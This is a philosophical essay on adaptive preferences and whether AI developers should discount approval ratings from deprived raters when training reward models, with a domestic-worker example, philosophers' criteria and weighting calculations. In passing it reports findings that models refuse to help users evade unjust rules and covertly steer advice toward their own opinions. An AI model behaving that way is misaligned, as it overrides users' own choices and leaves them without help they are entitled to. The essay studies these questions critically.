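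The remaining 15 workers who change their minds do so only after a year among women who claim their wages. Informed-desire tests, which count a desire as rational if it would survive full information and clear thinking, may count the earlier desires of people like them as rational. Richard Brandt's version asks whether a desire would survive repeated, vivid reminders of the relevant facts. Anita Superson, in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), argues that these tests don't rule out the slavish desires that oppression produces. A woman can know every statistic about late wages and still believe that a good servant doesn't ask for money.

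Susan Babbitt uses the example of the Deferential Wife, whose servility would affect how she interpreted any new information. If the wife learns that other women make their own decisions, she may conclude that their husbands are unlucky. Babbitt thinks the wife may need experiences that change who she is, and that these would give her some understanding she couldn't get from a list of facts.

This is a serious objection to any test that only adds information. But if the test also adds transformative experiences, its result depends on which experiences the developer chooses. A year among women who claim their wages might make the worker bolder, while a year in a strict religious order might make her more patient. To judge which year improved her judgment, the developer needs some standard of improvement, and so ends up relying on something like Nussbaum's list.

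Superson's proposal needs less than a full list. She would add to the informed-desire test a requirement that the person appreciate her own equal worth, and argues that anyone who does would find it irrational to adopt slavish desires. The worker who waits out of fear could pass, since she can believe she is her employer's equal and still risk dismissal. The worker who thinks women like her have no claim would fail. Begon, by contrast, treats this second worker's preference as rational when it fits the rest of her beliefs.

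Superson's test relies on the value of equal worth, so it isn't neutral, but many more people accept that value than would accept all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities. The test is less decisive when someone values sacrifice. A worker may think herself fully equal to the family that employs her and still choose not to make demands of them when they have fallen on hard times. An outsider could easily mistake this generosity for servility.

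### When the adapted life has become the better one

Even if we knew exactly what someone would have wanted in better conditions, that might be the wrong guide to what is good for her now. Terlazzo holds that, on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing, transformative experiences can make the life she has adapted to better for her than the alternative would now be, even if a different transformation might have served her earlier self better.

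Suppose a woman wanted to be a nurse at eighteen, but her family sent her into domestic service instead. At forty-five she loves the children she has raised and has no interest in nursing. Retraining would take years and separate her from the people she cares about most, so staying is probably better for her. But nursing school at eighteen would have changed her too, into someone who loved nursing and had more money and independence. She can therefore be right to want to stay now, even though she would have been right to object at eighteen.

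Begon makes a similar allowance. In one example, a woman gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her, and she has since spent years on philosophy. If she now has good reasons of her own for preferring philosophy, her preference is no longer misleading about her wellbeing, even though she would never have endorsed the teacher's influence. If she has no such reasons, Begon thinks she might do better to give philosophy up, but abandoning a long-standing plan may not improve her life.

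Counterfactual tests are ambiguous about when conditions improve. Asking whether a woman would approve of something "in better conditions" could mean conditions that improve tomorrow or conditions that had been better since her childhood. In the second case, she would have different skills, friends and attachments, so what she would want may be a poor guide for the woman she actually is.

What a woman would have approved in better conditions may still be a good guide for a girl who has not yet chosen. If a woman who has spent twenty-five years in domestic service approves advice to stay in it, her rating is good evidence of what to tell other women in her position, but much weaker evidence of what to tell an eighteen-year-old with a place at nursing school. A developer could give the rating full weight for users in the older woman's position and less for users who still have the choice. This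 would discount her approval for people in a different position without treating her as a bad judge of her own case. The same discount would apply to a contented banker's ratings if they helped decide what a girl with a talent for music should do.

### Hugh at length

Christiano's proposal contains part of the counterfactual test, because Arthur predicts Hugh's considered rating rather than his first reaction. If the domestic worker were in Hugh's place and wrongly believed that the inspectorate turns domestic workers away, a good prediction of her considered rating would account for her discovering the mistake. Ordinary RLHF lacks this safeguard, because the reward model learns from the ratings people actually gave.

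Hugh also considers the action in the world as it is, which is an advantage over tests that imagine better options. A worker who reflected for hours would still know that her employer could dismiss her, so Arthur would have no reason to recommend a complaint just because she would make one under better laws.

But a person can consider something at length without seeing it as she would if she had lived differently. In Hugh's place, the Deferential Wife could reflect all afternoon and still approve of moving to another city for her husband's job. She would still lack the experience that Babbitt thinks she needs and the sense of equal worth that Superson requires. She would also be reflecting alone, whereas Khader expects the people concerned to examine their preferences with others, who may raise objections they would never think of themselves.

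Christiano could expand the idealisation so that Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after a year in better conditions and many conversations with people unlike him. That would answer some of these criticisms, but it would revive Christiano's worry about what very long reflection might do to Hugh's priorities. It would also raise Terlazzo's problem, because this better-placed Hugh might want things that would no longer suit the actual Hugh whom Arthur has to help. Nobody could collect ratings from the better-placed Hugh, so Arthur's developers would have to decide for themselves what he would approve of.

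## Paternalism and the silencing of deprived people

A developer who works out what the domestic worker would approve of in a better life substitutes its judgment for hers. Critics call this paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's judgment for their own good. The charge fits some ways of handling her feedback better than others, and where it doesn't fit, she may still have a different complaint.

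### Her own life and her share of the say

Suppose the worker asks an AI system to write a friendly letter telling her employer to keep the three months' wages. Refusing for her own good would be paternalistic, because the wages are hers to give up. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes the principle that a model should explain any risks the person may not have considered and then respect the person's choice, because substituting its own judgment "usurps a choice". A system following this principle would tell the worker that she could claim the wages through the labour inspectorate, and would write the letter if she still wanted it.

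*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that uncritical compliance can also fail a vulnerable user, and observes that existing alignment methods treat safety and autonomy as a binary choice. There are middle courses. With the letter, for example, the system could also offer a version in which she agrees to wait without giving up her claim, and let her choose.

Some refusals don't serve the user's good at all, so they aren't paternalistic. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. If an employer forbids a live-in worker to contact other domestic workers, and the AI won't help her contact them discreetly, the refusal protects the rule and adds to the employer's power over her.

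Discounting her feedback is different again. If a developer halves the weight of her rating of the patient answer, she loses an equal voice in how the system advises other people, though she can still wait for her wages and nobody has overruled her. A town that counted tenants' votes at half weight would likewise wrong them without making their decisions for them.

Whether a deprived rater is entitled to an equal voice depends on whether her rating is more like a vote or more like testimony. Nobody has to believe all witnesses equally, but people can wrong a witness by doubting her for a bad reason, such as her accent. Philosophers call this epistemic injustice. Begon thinks unjustified mistrust of groups who already lack a voice may be a serious injustice of this kind, even if nobody interferes in their lives as a result.

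Discounting can become paternalistic if an assistant learns only from its own user. If the developer halves the weight of the worker's ratings in that case, its only possible reason is to protect her from her own judgment. A developer that discounts poor workers' ratings to give poor workers better advice does something similar on a larger scale. It doesn't overrule any individual, but it bypasses the group's judgment for the group's good.

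A developer may also discount approval for reasons unrelated to the rater's own good. *Liberalism, Adaptive Preferences, and Gender Equality* (2020) argues that the gendered division of labour often results from fully voluntary choices by women, and that justified political action may still have to go against some of them. A developer could similarly give less weight to a contented housewife's approval of advice that new mothers should give up paid work, because it doesn't want to spread that advice. It needn't claim that she has misjudged her own life. This avoids both paternalism and insult, but the developer can no longer call the discount a correction of her error. It has taken a political position on how families should divide work, and it owes people a political justification.

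Asking the worker again doesn't override her answer, and it gives her another chance to speak. But it can become pressure if the developer re-asks only those who gave an unwelcome answer. Suppose 60 of 100 workers prefer patience, and one person in ten switches answers for no particular reason when asked again. Re-asking only the 60 would lower that number to 54, and the developer might mistake the drop for progress.

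Khader explains that most feminists who oppose "hard" paternalism, which places heavy burdens on a person's chosen course of action, do so mainly because it tends to make oppressed people worse off. For instance, it can spread the view that they are poor judges of their own interests. It also loses information, because what looks like a mistake is often a correct judgment about how a change would affect them. Both worries also apply to discounting people's feedback, even when doing so isn't paternalistic. Suppose workers give a thumbs-down to an AI's advice to complain to the local inspector because the inspector is a friend of several employers. If the developer discounts that warning, the AI will keep sending people to the inspector.

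### The testimony of disabled people

Disability is a hard test for discounting because disabled people's accounts of their lives differ so much from what other people expect. Begon cites growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Many also refuse cures or argue against prenatal screening. In 1999, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called the gap between these accounts and others' expectations the "disability paradox". In their interviews with 153 disabled people, a little over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. This shows that good lives are common among seriously disabled people, but not that they are as common as among everyone else.

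Many people explain the paradox by adaptation, but they assume that disability is a great misfortune, which disabled people dispute when they say they are content. They reason that people in great misfortune often come to say they are content, so disabled people's contentment is no evidence about how bad disability is. Anyone who once believed that being gay was a misfortune could have dismissed contented gay people in the same way.

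The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has pressed this kind of objection. Barnes (2009) points to the growing number of disabled people who report that they are fine, and Barnes (2016) emphasises that discussing a marginalised group raises distinctive problems about knowledge. In a passage that Begon quotes, Barnes warns that misapplied models of adaptive preferences can "simply entrench pre-existing biases". Barnes also criticises Nussbaum's list. If bodily health is a basic good and disability is a lack of it, the list implies that a disabled life can't be as good as a similar life without the disability. A disabled person who disagrees then seems only to confirm that she has adapted. Begon replies that the capability approach needn't judge disability so negatively.

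An approval-trained AI could easily reproduce the bias. Suppose a man who has just lost the use of his legs asks what his life will be like. One answer mainly describes what he has lost, while another describes the ways many people in his position live well. Raters who use wheelchairs prefer the second answer. If the developer discounts their approval as a product of adaptation to disability, the system will learn what to tell him from people who have never used a wheelchair.

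Satisfaction scores should still be treated with some caution, because people such as those with permanent colostomy bags can be content with their lives and still want to be cured. But this gives little reason to doubt a person who turns down a cure, since she has expressed a preference as well as contentment.

Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, adds that both common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, would rule out blanket claims that disabled people's self-assessments are distorted. This criticism also applies to some defenders of disabled people, because disability bioethicists sometimes make such claims. A defender might say, for instance, that a disabled woman calls her life unbearable only because nobody has offered her decent home care. That could be true, but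 it would need evidence about her.

Discounting can also harm the people it is meant to help. *Adaptation and illness severity* describes an obvious affinity between getting used to an illness and forming an adaptive preference, and this matters when a health service decides how to share out treatment. Health economists often score a year of life from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose wheelchair users score a year of their own lives at 0.9, while people who have never used a wheelchair guess 0.6.

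| | Using wheelchair users' score | Using outsiders' score |
|---|---|---|
| Value per year of saving a wheelchair user's life | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Value per year of a cure | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the health service adopts the outsiders' score, cures look four times as valuable, but saving a disabled person's life looks a third less valuable.

Begon nonetheless wants to keep the concept of adaptive preferences. If everybody took contentment at face value, oppressed people who didn't recognise their own mistreatment might get no redress, and others might deny that it was mistreatment because "no one complains". In one of Begon's examples, a disabled person decides against university because universities tend to exclude disabled students. The choice is rational, and an AI that recommended an alternative to university might deserve a thumbs-up. But a developer who took the thumbs-up as evidence that disabled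 people don't want degrees would hide what the universities are doing wrong. Begon thinks calling the choice adaptive doesn't insult the person, because the fault lies in their circumstances, not their ability to reason.

Barnes would doubt a preference only when there is "a clear disconnect" between it and the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This test would cast doubt on the contentment reported by a battered woman who lives in fear, but not on that of most contented disabled people. Begon objects that women who have absorbed milder forms of sexism may feel no conflict, and that people also feel stress and fear in situations they prefer on the whole, as many new parents do. Barnes's test would therefore miss a good deal of adaptation, but it would wrongly silence fewer people than a rule that discounted everyone in bad circumstances.

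### Neither prisoners nor dupes

Feminist philosophers had a similar argument about women in other cultures. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two stock figures in discussions of these women: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who suffers oppression entirely against her will, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who has accepted its norms so completely that she imposes them on herself. A developer who pictured raters as prisoners would expect their approval to be feigned, and one who pictured them as dupes would expect it to be sincere but worthless.

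The veiled and secluded Sufi Pirzadi women are neither. They know what they lose through seclusion, but they also have what Narayan calls "real stakes" in it. Khader recounts that some of them depend on income from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity. If reformers closed the shrine, the women would lose that income and might not soon find another source. Narayan sees this as "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. The women lack the power to separate the veil from the income and standing that come with it, so they have to accept or reject all three together.

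If one of these women approved of advice on keeping up the veil, a developer might discount her rating as adapted. The developer would then lose the judgment of someone who knows what is in the bundle, including the shrine, which an outsider might never think to ask about. But her approval would still be poor evidence that she wants the bundle to stay as it is.

Narayan's test of autonomy is easy to pass. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and isn't subject to "literal outright coercion". The test suits Narayan's aim, which is to limit state interference, but the encyclopedia objects that such minimal accounts overlook how gender norms and oppression affect people's agency. Both can be right, because whether outsiders may override someone is a separate question from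 what her approval shows. The domestic worker probably passes the test, so an AI system should write her letter if she insists, but passing doesn't make her preference for patience a good guide to what the next worker needs.

### How ordinary people judge a woman who stays

Ordinary people rate many of the answers that AI systems learn from, so it matters whether they see a woman like Vasanti as a dupe. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues (2024) gave people a short story about a woman who endures domestic violence, and varied its cultural setting. The researchers asked them whether the woman's attitudes had adapted, whether those attitudes were rational, free and reflective of her identity, what she should do, and who was to blame.

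Participants often thought that the woman had adapted, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and her own. This puts them closer to philosophers who think that accepting abuse can be a sound response to bad alternatives than to those who see it as a failure of reason or autonomy. The cultural setting made no difference. Participants therefore don't seem to have seen the woman as Narayan's "dupe". However, survey respondents may try not to appear prejudiced, and Narayan was criticising theorists more than the general public.

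However, participants showed some tendency to blame the victim, and their gender and politics affected their judgments. If a developer asked a panel to decide whose approval was adapted, the verdicts could depend on who sat on it. A rater who blames the woman might also prefer an answer that scolds her.

A story of this kind leaves out most of what such a woman knows. According to the review *Decision-Making and Abuse, What Relationship in Victims of Violence?*, abused women deciding whether to leave consider their likely future with or without the abuser and whether the people around them will support them. Some stay to protect the family's image. A participant who reads a few lines about such a woman can find her decision rational without being able to tell whether it is right. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, note that the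 limitations of such stories and surveys have made researchers more interested in other methods, including ones that let participants explain themselves at length.

### Who would decide

Somebody has to decide which approval to discount. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them. It leaves the question open.

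Companies hold the data, so in practice they decide which approval to discount, and their commercial interests could influence that decision. Suppose that employers pay for the assistant the domestic worker uses. The company that trains it might find it convenient to treat workers' approval of advice about complaints as the product of anger, and their approval of advice to be patient as good sense. Or it might keep all approval of responses that bring users back. Outsiders who saw only the finished model would have trouble telling either policy from an honest correction.

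The company could leave the decision to a model, but models already tend to take over people's judgments. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. The users kept asking whether their choices were okay, and often adopted the AI's standards. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) finds that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. A model that does this might classify approval as adapted whenever it conflicted with the model's opinion. Users who had adopted the model's standards would then seem to confirm the classification.

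The remaining candidates are the people concerned. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argues in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002) that wanting to "save" other women implies superiority over them, and that it would be better to work with them. Khader's deliberative method has a similar aim. Poverty researchers do this on a large scale with the consensual method. They ask a cross-section of the public, including poor people, which items are necessities, and typically count an item as a necessity if at least half say it is. Anyone who lacks several of these items because she can't afford them counts as poor. Poor people thus help set the standard that researchers apply to them.

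*Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty*, which uses the method in a low-income African setting, discusses whether adaptation biases respondents' answers. If people who have never had schooling or medical care don't list them as necessities, the poverty standard will be too low. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing poor and rich respondents' lists. If the lists match, adaptation to poverty probably hasn't lowered the standard much, unless the rich expect equally little for the poor. If the lists differ, someone still has to decide which is right.

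Sen would leave that to public discussion. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he objects to theorists who fix a list of capabilities permanently, because people come to understand what they value partly by discussing it. Women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, began to demand clean water after a government programme. Before changing any weights, a developer could follow Sen by asking domestic workers to discuss which of their own ratings they would distrust and why.

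Domination also affects what people say in discussions. *The role of self-efficacy in women's autonomy for health and nutrition decision-making*, an interview study in rural Bangladesh, found that some women had withdrawn from household decisions because taking part caused conflict. Others gave their opinion but gave in if their husbands disagreed, and some said they had no opinion. One woman said that if her husband scolds her for needing something, "I just sit down and shut my mouth". If she did the same at a village meeting, she might appear to agree with whatever he said.

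In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen offers a partial answer. He wants public reasoning to include views from far away, so that a community's shared assumptions are scrutinised. Distant views may help people who have never heard a norm questioned, but they won't help a woman who knows what she thinks and is afraid to say it. She might speak at a meeting without husbands or employers, but the organisers would have to judge beforehand who has power over whom. That is still an outsider's judgment, but outsiders can check who pays or threatens whom more easily than whether a woman's wants are her own.

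### Approval formed by privilege

If approval should count for less when circumstances have distorted it, this must apply to comfortable circumstances too. Begon thinks that nearly everyone has some preferences whose real causes they can't see, although oppressed people are more likely to have preferences that mislead them about what they are owed. Privilege can mislead people in the opposite direction. Political philosophers call the opposite of adaptive preferences "expensive tastes". If satisfaction is the measure, a man who is miserable without champagne seems to need more money than a woman who is happy with water. Similarly, users accustomed to excellent service may give a thumbs-down to answers that would please other people. A developer that works hardest on whatever gets the most complaints will spend its effort on the people who are hardest to please.

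Discounting both groups equally has no effect, because only relative weights matter. If 60% of all raters prefer the patient answer, halving everyone's weight leaves the figure at 60%. To correct anything, a developer has to say whose judgment is worse on a particular question. The comfortable raters are probably worse judges of what it is like to depend on an employer, but if they have more schooling, they may well be better judges of how the complaints procedure works.

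Discounting ratings would also harm the domestic worker more than the banker. The banker has other ways to be heard, and few people will conclude from a discount that bankers can't manage their own affairs. The domestic worker may have few other chances to tell a technology company anything, and discounting her ratings would repeat what people already say about women like her. So even if the two groups' ratings are equally inaccurate, discounting them equally is justified only if the gain in accuracy is large enough to outweigh this extra harm.

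Judges don't hear cases involving companies they own shares in, and a similar rule could help with some approval from privileged people. Such judges are excluded because they stand to gain from one of the outcomes, not because anyone thinks they are irrational or have adapted to their circumstances. Likewise, a developer could discount the employer's approval of a letter that puts off the wages again, because the employer profits at the worker's expense. The developer would not have that reason to discount the worker's approval of patience, since she loses by waiting. The rule works only where the developer knows who gains from an answer, and it doesn't cover a comfortable stranger who gains nothing but can't imagine needing the money.

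## Running the criteria on feedback data

A developer who wants to leave out an employer's approval of a letter that delays wages only needs to know who gains from the letter. The philosophers' criteria for troubling approval require much more information. To apply one of them to thousands of ratings, a developer has to turn it into a filter, a rule for deciding from recorded information which feedback to discount, flag or ask for again. The filter's usefulness depends on what the developer would have to record, whether anyone can observe it, how often the filter would flag the wrong person, and how easily people could game it.

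### The criteria as filters

The table applies these four questions to the domestic worker's approval of the patient answer.

| Criterion | What the developer must record | Can anyone observe it? | Whom it would wrongly flag | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious formation | What caused the preference, and whether it would survive her learning the cause | Hardly ever, since she can't report a cause she doesn't know | People who have a good reason but can't put it into words | Give any plausible reason |
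| Endorsement | Whether she is glad, on reflection, to have the preference | Partly, by asking her | People with mixed feelings whose reluctant judgment is the sound one | Claim to have thought it over |
| Injustice in the history | Wrongs done to her, and how far they shaped this preference | The wrongs sometimes, their influence rarely | Mistreated people who judge well | Invent a wrong, or hide one |
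| Mechanism | The pressure on her, the ideas she had, and what experience taught her | Partly, from a detailed account | People who learned from experience but describe it in five words | Tell a story about experience |
| Content | The answers, and a list of basic goods | Yes | People for whom the bad-looking option is the least bad | Add a token mention of the inspectorate to a patient answer |
| Counterfactual approval | Her rating after better information, with her real options unchanged | Partly, by informing her and asking again | People who distrust the information, or who switch by chance | Slant the information |

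Content is the easiest criterion to apply, because the developer already has the answers that people rated. But a developer who discards every approval of the patient answer is choosing the other answer regardless of the ratings. Content is more useful for deciding which ratings to re-examine than which to discard.

People can game the criteria that depend on what they report. A worker who learns that her ratings count for more when she says she has thought carefully can say so every time. Paid raters have a stronger motive to misreport, since they might lose work if they are flagged. Few people would fake an unconscious cause, but a developer could rarely detect a real one.

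Injustice is partly observable. Bank records or a court ruling may prove that an employer withheld wages, but they can't show how this affected the worker's preferences. A developer who knew only that she had been cheated would flag her feedback whether she had given up hope or was waiting until she found another job.

The counterfactual criterion is probably the most practical of the six if the developer changes only the worker's information. She rates the two answers, reads a short note about the inspectorate, and rates them again. But whoever writes the note can influence the result. A note that gives the share of complaints that succeed but omits how many complainants lose their jobs will make patience look like a mistake.

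### What the datasets contain

Most public datasets record only enough for the test based on content. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares several and notes that Anthropic's 2022 dataset of 169,352 comparisons doesn't separate the data by rater, so nobody can check whether a particular person always prefers cautious advice. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, is much richer, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a median of 67 comparisons each. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The researchers also built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but none of these traits shows whether a woman's employer owes her money or can read her phone.

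Companies publish less about their own raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. The older disclosures suggest that few raters were severely deprived. According to the summary in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's raters for the 2022 work all lived in the United States, and more than 70% had a university degree. A filter for deprivation would have affected little of such a group's feedback.

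Even a developer who wants to treat everyone equally needs some information about raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that nobody can learn from anonymous comparisons which answer is best on average across different types of people. Suppose 55% of workers choose the patient answer. They might all prefer it slightly, by 0.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Or a tenth of them might prefer it by 40 points, because a complaint would ruin them, while the rest are indifferent and choose at random. The average preference is 0.2 points in the first case and 4 in the second, but the developer sees 55% in both.

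Shirali and colleagues also found that developers can make a useful correction once they know which pairs of answers came from the same person, even without knowing that person's name or income. This helps them estimate how much people differ, but not whether anyone has adapted.

### Income, country and gender

A developer who can't observe adaptation may instead use a proxy, a recorded trait that is supposed to correlate with it. Income, the obvious candidate, would miss people like Nora, who are dominated without being poor. Current income is also a weak indicator of past deprivation. A woman who grew up hungry and now earns a good salary may still expect very little, while a student from a rich family may have almost no income for a few years.

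Country is a worse proxy. Raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. A filter that treated raters in India as deprived would discount the approval of people who were paid far more for this work than most domestic workers earn in any of the five countries.

Gender would fail as a criterion in another way. In the study by Ali and colleagues, women rated AI responses as more toxic and more stereotyped than men did. If a developer gave women's ratings less weight on the theory that women have learned to put up with more, it would be discriminating by sex, and the trained model would be more likely to produce the responses women objected to.

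There is some evidence that traits of this kind predict little about how individuals rate. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables could explain why some raters contradict themselves more than others, and found that they explained little or none of the variation. Inconsistency is different from adaptation, and income might predict adaptation better, but a developer shouldn't assume that it does.

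To improve on these proxies, a developer would have to ask people more personal questions, such as whether their employer owes them wages, whether anyone has threatened them and whether they could leave. The answers could be used against the people who gave them. If the data leaked, an employer might recognise a live-in nanny from her district, her age and the date of her complaint, even without her name. A government could demand the records to find workers without residence permits.

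A worker who took this risk would tell a company the most sensitive facts about her life, and the company would then count her opinion for less. If she refused to answer, her rating would presumably keep its full weight. The filter would therefore mainly reduce the influence of people who trusted the developer, and anyone who understood it would have reason not to answer.

A developer could reduce the danger by using the answers once to set a weight and then deleting them. That would protect the worker against later leaks but make mistakes harder to correct, because the answers would no longer be available if she wanted to challenge the weight or an auditor wanted to check how often the filter was wrong.

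### Having a model read the reasons

Written reasons seem more promising, because a comment such as "She would sack me" shows why a worker prefers patience. Other comments are ambiguous, such as "There's no use asking", which might come from someone who has given up or someone who has asked four times.

Raters seldom write about their own situation unprompted. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. Words about facts appeared in 25.1% of the records, words about ethics in 1.8% and words about fairness in 0.7%. In PRISM's survey, which asked people in general terms how an AI should behave, words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of responses. Keyword counts are crude, but they suggest that ordinary explanations of a choice would give a classifier little evidence about the rater's situation unless the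 developer asked for it.

Hundreds of thousands of explanations are too many to read by hand, so a developer would probably use a language model to apply the criteria. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives some idea of how accurate this might be. The researchers had GPT-4o judge which of two responses was closer to a given set of values, and checked it against 120 comparisons they had labelled by hand. The model matched their labels 85.8% of the time on secular versus traditional values, and 78.3% on self-expression versus survival values (survival values concern economic and physical security). Newer models may do better. But inferring from one sentence why a stranger wants something is harder than judging the values in a text, and no one has a set of correct answers to check those inferences against.

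The stated reason may also have little to do with the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant was shown an answer they had rejected about why Lucifer is called the morning star. It wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

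The domestic worker would probably notice if someone reversed her view about her own wages. Wu's participants judged unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed more of the swaps when the subject was their own moral attitudes. Some of Wu's participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap. So reasons contain some information about choices, but a classifier that treats them as accurate will sometimes classify an explanation the rater made up afterwards.

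Language models have a similar weakness. When Wu put explicit pressure on models that had correctly recorded their own choice, the median model gave in in 91.4% of trials. If a developer asked a model, "This rater is poor. Has she adapted?", the model might agree because of how the question was worded. It would be safer to show the model the rater's reason without her background, and to check the answer by repeating the question with the opposite suggestion.

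Education affects the wording too. One worker writes, "No point, she'd throw me out." Another writes, "I judge the risk of retaliation to outweigh the expected benefit." Both give the same reason, but a model might classify the first comment as resignation and the second as deliberation. A developer could test for this by rewriting the same reasons in different styles and checking whether the verdicts change. If deliberate-sounding comments kept their full weight, paid raters could also learn to paste them in.

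### What the weight does to the result

Once a filter has flagged some ratings, the developer has to decide how much they count. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which applies data weighting to reward models, gives the usual training loss for a single comparison. If comparison i has weight w_i, the total loss is

L = −Σ w_i log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training adjusts the scores r to minimize L. Each term is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, so training pulls the scores towards the rater's choice, and a larger weight strengthens that pull. A weight of 1 leaves a comparison as it was, 0.5 halves its pull, and 0 removes it. If all the ratings concern the same two answers, the loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals A's share of the total weight, so the reward model learns the result of a weighted vote.

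In an invented example, 1,000 raters, 300 of them deprived, compare two answers. Answer A advises accepting the situation, and answer B sets out the options. A gets 80% of the deprived raters' votes (240) and 40% of the others' (280), so it wins with 52%.

Suppose that 120 of the 240 deprived raters who chose A have adapted, while the other 120 rightly fear retaliation. The developer runs a filter on the deprived group that correctly flags 70% of the adapted raters, or 84 people. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 180 raters in the group, or 36 people (24 who fear retaliation and 12 who chose B). So 36 of its 120 flags, or 30%, are mistakes.

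The last column below shows how often a language model would give answer A after training, based on the exact solution described earlier with λ = 0.25 and equal starting probabilities for the two answers.

| Treatment of flagged ratings | Weight for A | Weight for B | A's share | A's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 520 | 480 | 52.0% | 58% |
| Half weight | 466 | 474 | 49.6% | 48% |
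| Removed | 412 | 468 | 46.8% | 38% |

The same flags can produce a system that usually recommends resignation or one that usually doesn't, depending on how much weight the flagged ratings keep. A wins if they keep more than about 58%, and B wins if they keep less.

One reasonable rule is to weight each flagged rating by the chance that it is sound. That chance is 30% here, which gives A 48.5%, so B wins. But the chance depends on how many people have adapted. If only 30 of the 300 deprived raters had adapted, the same filter would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag 54 of the other 270. Since 54 of the 75 flags would be wrong, the rule would give flagged ratings a weight of 72%, and if the deprived raters' votes were the same as before, A would win with 51.3%. With the same votes and the same filter, the winner therefore depends on how many raters have adapted, which the developer doesn't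 know.

With these error rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 22% of the group have adapted. The rates are not unusually bad. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time on its harder task. If a classifier were that accurate about both adapted and unadapted raters, and 10% of the group had adapted, about 71% of its flags would be wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test.

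Using deprivation itself as the filter would be cruder still, because it would flag all 300 deprived raters, 180 of them wrongly.

Whatever weight the developer chooses, the average obscures the 120 people who rightly fear retaliation, for whom answer A is right. If the filter makes B win, the system will more often urge people like them to make a complaint that could get them fired, and the filter will also have removed 24 of their warnings. If A wins, people who could safely claim their wages will more often be told to give up the money. No single ranking of the two answers suits both groups, so the reward model's ranking would have to depend on whether the user's question indicates that she could safely complain.

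A developer might not notice if the filter made things worse. When Wu swapped the chosen and rejected labels in 10% of a dataset, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% of the labels did much more harm when they came from close comparisons than from easy ones, and a 52% majority is about as close as a comparison gets. A mistaken filter removes good ratings instead of reversing them, which is milder, but a normal accuracy score still wouldn't show that the filter had done no damage.

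### Weighting raters by reliability

Developers can build on existing methods for weighting raters. Researchers have been estimating raters' reliability since at least 1979, when the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for inferring people's error rates and the correct answers together. The procedure guesses the correct answers, scores each rater against that guess, gives better-scoring raters more weight in a new guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

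Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this approach to train language models. They estimate each rater's reliability, infer the preferred answer, and give a comparison more weight when reliable raters agree about it. With 227 raters and 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, this raised one model's win rate on a set of difficult questions to 46.6%, from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimisation. The gains varied between methods and models, and a few scores fell slightly.

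Such a method measures agreement, which is a poor guide to whether a preference is adapted. If adapted workers are a minority, the method will rate them as unreliable, but it will do the same to workers who know more about retaliation than everyone else. If adapted workers are the majority, it will treat their shared resignation as the true preference and rate the worker who wants her wages as unreliable. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer.

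Their method also classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a simple vote, and dropped them from training. Dropping ties makes sense if disagreement is noise, but in the wage example a near-even split is informative because it shows that the right advice depends on the worker's circumstances. The lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had rated very few answers, so a domestic worker who used the assistant only twice could also get a low score.

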